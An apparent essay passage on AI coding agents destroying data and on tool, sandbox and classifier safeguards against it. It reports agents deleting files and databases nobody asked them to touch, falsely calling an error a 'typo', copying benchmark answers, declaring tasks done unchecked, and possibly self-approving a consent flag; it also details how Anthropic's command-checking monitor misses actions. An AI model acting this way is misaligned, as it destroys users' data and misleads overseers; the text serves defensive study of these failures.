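Some accidents by agents do look like slips. A post on OpenAI's forum, *Potential destructive command mis-parsing on Windows*, describes how Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, tried to delete a small temporary folder. Its command passed through two shells before reaching `rmdir`, which on Windows can delete a folder and everything in it. The poster's best guess is that the folder's name got lost on the way, so the command applied to the whole workspace. Tom's Hardware's *Claude nukes a developer's 700 GB home directory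 while testing deletion safeguards* blames another loss on a "variable collision", which presumably means that a script used one name for two different values. That is close to the unset variables that Beck worried about in 2003, and the shell runs the faulty command whether a person or an agent wrote it.

An agent's own description is a poor guide to which kind of error it made. The Tom's Hardware article *Claude Opus 5 mistakenly deletes dev’s entire profile directory during routine backup* quotes the agent's apology for a "typo", but the agent had mistaken the user's home directory for a temporary backup.

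*VeriHarm-Bench* (2026) comes closest to a count. It contains 150 tasks in which agents had caused harm while doing what they were asked. Its taxonomy labels 58 percent of the cases as acting on things outside the task and 51.3 percent as deleting, wiping or truncating data, and a case can have both labels. Acting on things outside the task suggests a misjudgment more often than a garbled command. But the labels come from matching keywords in model-written summaries, and the researchers chose the cases because they involved harm, so the percentages don't show how often agents cause harm or what goes wrong in ordinary use.

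On this evidence, most of agents' destructive errors are probably mistakes, meaning errors of intention. This counts overeager actions as mistakes, which they are from the owner's point of view. Ordinary confirmation prompts catch few mistakes, so this further weakens the case for them.

### How often it happens

Qu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Overeager Coding Agents*, built 500 harmless-looking tasks, each with a trap that a careful agent could avoid. In one, the user asks the agent to tidy up a folder of five files. Two are obvious trash, two belong to the project, and the fifth, `.env.old`, holds the only copy of the production system's passwords. Claude Code with Sonnet 4.6 deleted all five. Three of the four agent programs tested on this task destroyed the passwords.

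They ran the tasks about 7,500 times in all, with the programs' own permission checks turned off, and counted a run as overeager if the agent did anything the request had not authorized. The table gives the rates for the three models they tried in every program.

| Agent program | Sonnet 4.6 | MiniMax-M2.7 | GLM-4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | 27.7% | 11.8% | 12.8% |
| Codex CLI | 5.4% | 6.6% | 13.5% |
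| Gemini CLI | 10.4% | 10.0% | 13.1% |
| OpenHands | 1.1% | 0.2% | 4.5% |

The same model overreached 25 times as often in Claude Code as in OpenHands. Qu and colleagues attribute the gap to OpenHands asking before it continues. Asking didn't seem to reduce task completion, since OpenHands completed 75 percent of its tasks and Claude Code 70 percent, although the OpenHands figures leave out runs that timed out.

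*SNARE* (Qu, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a second study by much of the same team, casts doubt on that explanation. It ran 10,000 tasks with four agent programs and five models, and found overeager behavior in 19.5 percent of runs. The worst combination was OpenHands with GLM-5, at 57.2 percent, and the best was Gemini CLI with GPT-5.3-Codex, at 4.8 percent. The two studies used different models and scoring, so they don't directly contradict each other. But OpenHands was the safest program in the first study and part of the worst combination in the second, so it can't be safe simply because it asks. Both studies found that the program around the model made more difference than the model did.

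Neither figure measures how often accidents happen in daily use, because every task in the first study contained a trap, and the second steered its runs toward the situations in which each agent had been most prone to overstep, and added text to increase the pressure. Overeager actions also include some that destroy nothing, such as reading a password file or creating an unwanted file. To count only lost files, a benchmark could compare the project before and after each run, as *SWE-MISBEHAVIOR* (2026) does, and mark the run if an original file has disappeared without a request. The first study's automatic scoring was also somewhat harsh. When a person rechecked 50 runs, about a quarter of the flagged ones turned out to be fine, all in one category of task.

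So the chance that a given deletion is an error, the p in the test for protective defaults, is unknown for agents, as it is for people. But these studies show that agents from several companies sometimes destroy things nobody asked them to touch, with no attacker involved.

Instructions can affect how often an agent overreaches. On 76 paired tasks, Claude Code with GLM-4.6 never overreached when the request stated what the agent was allowed to do, but overreached 17.1 percent of the time when the researchers removed that passage. Across the larger set, where they also varied other features, the difference was only 2.6 percentage points. PocketOS also had written instructions, including a rule against guessing. Crane concluded that such rules are only advice, and that whoever receives the command has to enforce the limits.

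### What agents do better than people

The case against protective defaults has always been mainly about friction, but an agent won't add `-f` or turn a setting off out of irritation. An extra step uses some computing and causes a short delay, usually while the user is doing something else. In the earlier example, where operators caught 16 percent of errors, prompting on every deletion took 13 times as much time as it saved. The same prompt would be worthwhile for an agent that caught as many errors, provided that a second of the agent's time mattered less to its owner than a thirteenth of a second of their own. If the tool passes the question on to a person, it takes up human time again, and habituation returns.

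An agent can also read the manual before every command, which no person does. Railway's documentation warned that the API deleted volumes permanently and that wiping a volume deleted its backups. By its own account, the PocketOS agent had not read how volumes worked before it deleted one. Because an agent may skip the manual, a tool would do better to put the important facts in its reply, which the agent will get anyway.

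Refusals work particularly well for agents if they include a reason. A script usually fails when a command is refused, and its owner finds out later. When Anthropic's check blocks a command, the agent receives the explanation and can try something safer. In a test on 10,000 real actions by agents that Anthropic employees were using, the check wrongly blocked 0.4 percent, and Anthropic says the agent typically needs a single retry after such an error. However, some agents look for another route after a refusal, so a refusal in one tool is not enough to protect data that the agent can reach in other ways.

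An agent's user has usually written down what they want, so software can compare the agent's commands with the request. Anthropic's check does this, and it missed 17 percent of 52 real overeager actions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the check had identified the danger but treated something the user had said as broader permission than it was. For example, a request to "clean up the PR", meaning a set of proposed changes to a project, does not give permission to overwrite the project's history. The written request is better evidence of purpose than any tool had before, but it was vague in the same places where the agent had gone wrong.

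## How are tools being redesigned for agents?

Programmers are adding protection for agents both inside individual tools and around all of them. A tool can work out exactly what data a command would destroy, but an agent can often reach the same data without using that tool. A sandbox or an automated check covers nearly everything the agent runs, but usually has less information about the data at risk. Some published advice on making tools easier for agents to use would remove protection that people still get.

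### A stricter default for agents

The database software company Prisma makes a command-line tool, also called Prisma, for changing a database's structure. Its `prisma migrate reset` command deletes everything in the database and rebuilds it empty. Prisma intends the command for development databases only. It normally asks for confirmation, but `--force` skips this step.

Since August 2025, the command `prisma migrate reset --force` has still worked for people but has failed with an error message when several well-known AI agents run it. Burk (2025), in *ORM 6.15.0, AI Safety Guardrails for Destructive Commands & More*, announced that Prisma would recognize Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Qwen Code, Cursor, Aider and Replit. According to Sundarani (2026), in *What to Put in Your AGENTS.md So Your Agent Handles the Database*, the error message tells the agent to stop, explain to the user what it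 was about to do and why it is irreversible, and continue only with the user's explicit consent. The agent should also confirm whether the database is for development or production.

A tool can recognize an agent by the environment variables that the agent's program passes to every program it starts. Garbas gives `CLAUDECODE` and `GEMINI_CLI` as examples. A script that the agent writes and runs normally inherits these variables, so the tool can detect the agent there too. But an agent whose variable the tool doesn't check for still gets the trusting default. The tool could instead refuse whenever no terminal is attached. This would catch many more agents, but it would also break ordinary scripts that reset a test database every night.

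The user's consent reaches the tool through another environment string, `PRISMA_USER_CONSENT_FOR_DANGEROUS_AI_ACTION`. According to Prisma's documentation, the agent sets this string itself once the user agrees, then runs the command again. Technically, the string is a second `--force`, since the tool cannot check whether the agent asked anyone. Prisma (2025) therefore overstated the feature when it wrote in its release notes that it "ensures" that an AI tool does not carry out irreversible operations automatically.

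The longer name may still make a difference, because an agent that sets the consent string without asking is making a false statement about its user, whereas one that adds `--force` is using a documented flag. A model trained to be honest may be less likely to make that false statement, but Prisma gives no figures on how often agents do it anyway. The message also gives the agent the important facts just before the deletion, when an overeager agent most needs them.

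It helps less if the agent misunderstands the user. Anthropic's automated check sometimes treated a vague request as broader permission than it was, and an agent could do the same with "yes, fix the migration". The question about production doesn't help if the agent and the user both believe they are looking at the test copy. An owner who wants proof of consent needs a confirmation method that the agent can't use, as Jer Crane demanded after the PocketOS deletion. The simplest method is to have the user type the reset command in their own terminal.

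Sundarani recommends that programmers also give their agents a written rule to show them Prisma's message and "never self-approve it", but the tool can't enforce that rule. The refusal applies even to a throwaway database, where a reset does no harm, and it covers only Prisma's own commands. An agent can still delete a table and its contents by sending `DROP TABLE` through any other database program.

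### Taking the reset away

Prisma 8 has no reset command. Madden (2026), who presented this version in July 2026 in *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, argues that cases of agents wiping databases "aren't really agent failures" but tool failures. Madden writes that for decades database tools relied on users to know what they were doing, that users got the blame if they lost data, and that agents fall into the same traps faster.

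Madden's best evidence is how Prisma used to behave. Older versions suggested a reset whenever the database got into a state they couldn't manage. When a warning stopped a command that was running unattended, the error message named the flag that would bypass the warning. An agent trying to finish a task would naturally add that flag. In one incident Madden cites, an agent responding to a request about a single field dropped 87 tables, because a settings file pointed to the production database and the tool did not check.

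In Prisma 8, the programmer or agent edits a "contract", a description of every table and field the application needs, and the tool changes the database to match. If a change would destroy data, the command `db update` prompts for confirmation when run at a terminal. Without a terminal, it stops and returns a machine-readable list of the destructive steps.

The operator can accept those steps with `-y`, but the flag covers only the steps in the current plan. If an agent removes a customer's phone number from the contract, the plan will include deleting the phone column, and `-y` will permit only that deletion. The agent would have to empty the contract before it could use this command to empty the whole database.

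This limits the damage, but Madden doesn't say that the agent has to read the list before it uses `-y`. An agent that adds the flag out of habit accepts whatever the plan contains. If it has carelessly removed the orders table from the contract, `db update -y` will delete the orders. Like GNU `rm`'s refusal to delete `/`, the design makes a total loss much less likely but still allows smaller ones.

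Another safeguard, aimed at mistakes, is a version check. Each database records which version of the contract it matches, and each migration (a prepared set of changes) states the version it starts from. If the two differ, the migration does not run. This is close to Norman's "sensibility checks", because it uses a fact about the database as well as the typed command. Madden lists a wrong connection string, the text that tells the tool which database to use, among the errors this prevents. But if both databases are at the same version, as when a test copy is up to date with production, a migration meant for one would still run on the other.

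Prisma 8 also no longer uses a shadow database, a scratch database that the old tool emptied at the start of every run without asking. If someone pasted the address of a real database into the shadow database setting, planning a migration would erase the real database.

Removing the reset inconveniences programmers less because they can create a new database instead of emptying the old one. Prisma's `create-db` command creates one that is automatically deleted after 72 hours.

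Prisma has a commercial interest in this argument. It runs a hosted database service, and if accidents are tool failures, the remedy is a better tool, which it offers. Madden's criticism of Prisma's own earlier versions is more credible because it is unflattering to the company. No count supports the claim that most data loss caused by agents comes from a handful of database commands. A better database tool would not have helped PocketOS, which lost its database through a hosting company's API, or the developer who lost 48,218 files to a script that the agent had written.

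Madden concedes the main objection, that a tool can't protect a database from a program that holds the database's credentials. Such a program can connect directly and run any command, and Prisma 8 can only report afterward that the database no longer matches its record. Prisma plans to offer a service that takes a backup and then makes the changes on its own servers. The agent would hold a token for the service instead of the database's administrator credentials. PocketOS's agent also had only a token, but it allowed more than its owner realized, so the protection will depend on what Prisma's tokens permit.

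### Prompts that become flags

Some programmers have been removing prompts because agents can't answer them. Mistral AI's *Spaces* (2026) describes a tool that the French company built for its own staff. Its setup command displayed a menu, but an agent that ran it received raw color codes and couldn't press the arrow keys. Mistral's programmers gave every question an equivalent flag. They also added `-y`, which makes the tool take each answer from a flag or a default, and fail with an error if it can't. McIlroy and colleagues had similarly told programmers in 1978 not to insist on interactive input.

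Other guidelines agree. Cursor's *CLI for Agents* calls for flags instead of interactive prompts, error messages an agent can act on, and previews. The skills.sh version, *CLI for agents*, tells programmers to offer `--yes` or `--force` "to skip confirmations while keeping the safe default for humans". A checklist by nibzard goes further, recommending that tools turn `--yes` on by default whenever an agent is running them.

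A tool that followed nibzard's advice literally would ask a person to confirm before deleting a server but delete it immediately for an agent, the reverse of Prisma's rule. Railway's defaults had the same flaw when PocketOS lost its database.

These guidelines wrongly treat two kinds of prompt alike. Replacing "Which environment?" with a flag such as `--env staging` is an improvement, because the agent has to state its answer and anyone reading the command can check it. But replacing "Are you sure?" with `--yes` doesn't show what the agent thinks it is deleting, so it removes the protection along with the friction unless a preview or a refusal takes the prompt's place. A better replacement would be a flag that names what the agent expects to delete, such as `--delete-tables test_orders`. The tool would refuse to run if the plan included deleting any other table.

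Defaults can cause a similar problem. Mistral wants every flag to have a sensible default when nobody is at the terminal. If the agent doesn't name a settings file, Mistral's tool looks for one in the directories above the current one. This is convenient when building a project, but a command that deletes things might pick up another project's settings. For a destructive command, a missing target should probably be an error.

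Previews also vary in what they show. In *You Need to Rewrite Your CLI for AI Agents*, Poehnelt describes a tool for Google's office programs that was designed for agents from the start. Its `--dry-run` flag checks a request on the user's own computer without contacting Google. This catches badly formed parameters, but it can't list the files that a deletion would affect, because that information is on Google's servers. If the agent gives a valid name for the wrong folder, the preview will find no problem. `git clean -n`, by contrast, lists the files it would delete.

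Poehnelt's advice on refusals is more useful, and treats the agent as "an untrusted caller". Agents invent inputs that people rarely type, such as the path `../../.ssh`, which leads out of the project to a folder of private keys. The tool refuses to write output outside the current directory, and rejects identifiers containing characters that agents tend to insert by mistake. Hardly anyone wants these inputs, so the refusals rarely get in the way, like the protective defaults that Unix maintainers accepted.

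The same tool comes with written advice telling agents to preview every change and ask the user before deleting anything. PocketOS also had written rules. These guidelines are based on programmers' experience with their own tools, and none includes a count of the accidents the advice prevented.

### Is silence a problem for a model?

In 2024 it seemed that language models might struggle with the terse Unix style. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) built a set of commands for a model to fix bugs with, and compared it with an ordinary Linux shell. They worried that shell commands that edit files without printing anything were "potentially confusing for models", so whenever a command printed nothing, their system told the model that the command had run successfully and produced no output.

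GPT-4 Turbo solved 18 percent of 300 tasks with SWE-agent's special commands. The widely quoted advantage of 10.7 percentage points is over a shell agent that had not seen a worked example. SWE-agent had seen one, and a shell agent that had also seen one solved 11 percent, so the fairer gap is 7 points. The experiment didn't test the message about commands that produce no output separately from the other changes.

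SWE-agent rejected any edit that introduced a serious error such as broken syntax, showed the model the error and asked it to try again. Without this check, the success rate fell from 18 to 15 percent. The difference was only nine tasks, but it fits the idea that agents can benefit from a refusal that comes with a reason.

Models have since become much better at using a plain shell. The group behind SWE-agent also made mini-SWE-agent. Its only tool is Bash, the standard Linux shell, according to the documentation for *mini-swe-agent 2.3.0*. The agent has solved more than 74 percent of SWE-bench Verified, a checked set of 500 similar tasks. SWE-bench now uses this setup to compare models.

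Most of that improvement presumably comes from better models, so it doesn't show whether special commands still help. Yang, Yu and Desell (2026) tested this in *When Does Restricting a Coding Agent to execute_code Help?* by keeping the model the same and changing its tools. Claude Code and Codex worked with their usual tools, with Bash and no editing tools, or with a single tool for running code. Success rates differed by less than three percentage points, although costs varied more.

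Mini-SWE-agent, however, shows the model whether a command succeeded even when the command prints nothing. In a copy of its template published by plmsmile, the model receives each command's return code, a number that a Unix program gives when it ends, with zero meaning success. The surrounding program supplies the confirmation that `rm` leaves out, so `rm` can stay quiet.

But an exit code of zero from `rm` means only that it deleted what the command named. If the agent named the wrong folder, the code is still zero. To notice that mistake, an agent needs the same details a person would, such as the folder's full path.

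### A plain shell inside a barrier

A plain shell may even be the better choice for office work. In *Is Bash All You Need?*, Mak, Suresh and colleagues (2026) gave two models the same workplace tasks with different tools. In a simulated software company, agents with only Bash scored 22 to 25 percentage points higher than agents with a catalog of 60 ready-made functions. On tasks from banking, consulting and law, the advantage was 5 to 7 points. Bash was also cheaper.

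These results count against the view in *From Human Interfaces to Agent Interfaces* (2026) that software should be redesigned for machine callers, at least if the redesign replaces the shell. Part of the gap may come from the catalog, which the researchers had to write for the simulated company and which left out some of what an agent could do through the shell. Still, taking the shell away from an agent seems to put it at a considerable disadvantage, and it doesn't guarantee safety, since the catalog included functions for deleting files and whole projects.

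Giving agents a shell also has drawbacks. In the simulated company, agents with a shell most often failed by declaring a task finished without checking it. While preparing the study, Mak and colleagues also found agents copying answers from the benchmark's public grading scripts, or reading the files of simulated coworkers they were supposed to contact. They blocked the website that hosted the scripts and encrypted the files. They recommend Bash as an agent's sole tool only when the user can isolate whatever the agent runs.

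Isolation means that the operating system limits what the agent's processes can reach. Prisma's *How to Use AI Safely and Responsibly* describes Claude Code's sandbox, which works this way on macOS and Linux. The agent can change files only in the project directory, and its network traffic goes through a filter that allows only certain sites. The same limits apply to every program the agent starts, including scripts it has just written, so `rm` needs no more safeguards than it had in 1971. Recoverable deletion in the kernel would have had the same advantage over a safer `rm`, because it would have covered every program that deletes files.

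According to the Prisma guide, turning off all permission prompts is safe inside a sandbox like this, because the agent can't destroy anything outside the project. The agent can still destroy everything inside the project, including the Git history and any files Git isn't tracking, so the owner needs a copy somewhere else.

A sandbox also does little to protect data on other computers. The request that deleted PocketOS's database was an ordinary message to Railway, and a filter that allowed traffic there would have let it through. The safety of remote data depends on what the agent's credentials permit. The guide recommends read-only credentials by default, and short-lived ones when an agent has to change something.

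Anthropic describes sandboxing as safe but high-maintenance, because the user has to configure each new capability, and anything that needs the network or the rest of the computer weakens the isolation. In one of the guide's examples, Claude Code starts in a container with the network switched off, but it needs the network to reach a model that normally runs on someone else's servers.

### A model that checks each command

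Claude Code's automated check, called auto mode, needs less setup. It lets some actions through without review, such as reading a file or editing one in the project. Anthropic trusts these edits because the user can review them in version control, but that is true only of files the project tracks. Shell commands go to the check unless the user has already approved that specific kind of command.

The check has two stages:

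1. A model answers yes or no to whether it should block the command, without reasoning first. Its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
2. If the answer is yes, the model considers the same command again, this time reasoning step by step, and makes the final decision.

Most commands pass the first stage, so the slower reasoning is seldom needed. Anthropic's figures show what the second stage changes:

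| | Ordinary actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| First stage alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

The second stage removes about 95 percent of the false alarms, but it also lets through some dangerous commands that the first stage caught. The test included only 52 overeager actions, so the true miss rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 percent.

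Suppose an agent runs 10,000 commands, ten of which are dangerous. At these rates, the check would stop about eight of the dangerous commands and block about 40 harmless ones, and the agent would usually need one more attempt after each mistaken block. A person who took three seconds to review each command would spend more than eight hours and, if they did no better than Anthropic's testers, would stop one or two of the dangerous ones. An owner with irreplaceable data might prefer the first stage alone, which would stop about nine dangerous commands but block about 850 harmless ones.

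The check receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or tool output. Anthropic removed the explanations so that the agent couldn't persuade the check to approve something, and the output because strangers can plant instructions in it. In tests, adding both made the check worse at catching overeager actions. A version that received only the commands missed the fewest overeager actions, but it blocked things that users had plainly asked for.

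This design has a drawback when the important fact is in a tool's output. If Prisma 8 refuses an update and lists the tables it would delete, the agent receives that list. When the agent tries again with `db update -y`, a check built this way has the user's request and the new command, but not the list. According to its August 2026 article, Anthropic has since addressed one such case by giving the check the current state of the project's files before a Git command that could discard unsaved work.

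When the check blocks a command, the agent receives an instruction not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user, or stops if no user is present. Some actions, such as sending secrets to an outside site, stay blocked even if the user requests them, so the user has to leave auto mode or run the command personally. An organization can add its own such rules, which lets the owner of the data overrule the operator.

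### Safer sessions, or more flags?

Anthropic's strongest evidence from real use is its comparison of flagged sessions. In those sessions, serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested was rarer in auto mode (2.4 percent) than under manual approval (6.3 percent). Auto mode also did better at every other severity level Anthropic tested.

However, the percentages are shares of flagged sessions, not all sessions, so they could differ even if both modes were equally safe. For example, each mode might have 10,000 sessions, 12 of them harmful. If the safety systems flagged 190 manual sessions and 500 automatic ones, including all the harmful ones, the harmful share of flagged sessions would be 6.3 percent in manual mode and 2.4 percent in auto mode. These counts are invented, since Anthropic published only the percentages. But automatic sessions could plausibly be flagged more often, because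 auto mode lets an agent work longer without a pause, and a longer session has more chances to set off a flag.

Longer sessions also have more chances to go wrong, which would make auto mode look worse than it is. Users chose their own mode, and the sessions came only from accounts that had agreed to let Anthropic use their data. It is hard to say whether these factors make auto mode look better or worse overall. A trial that randomly assigned users to a mode and counted harm across all their sessions would give a much clearer answer.

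In the results from the 1,053 testers, the check blocked far more dangerous commands than people did, and this finding doesn't depend on which sessions were flagged. Auto mode is therefore probably safer than approving commands by reflex. But Anthropic says that switching to auto mode is "arguably a regression" for someone who actually reads every command, and it still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.
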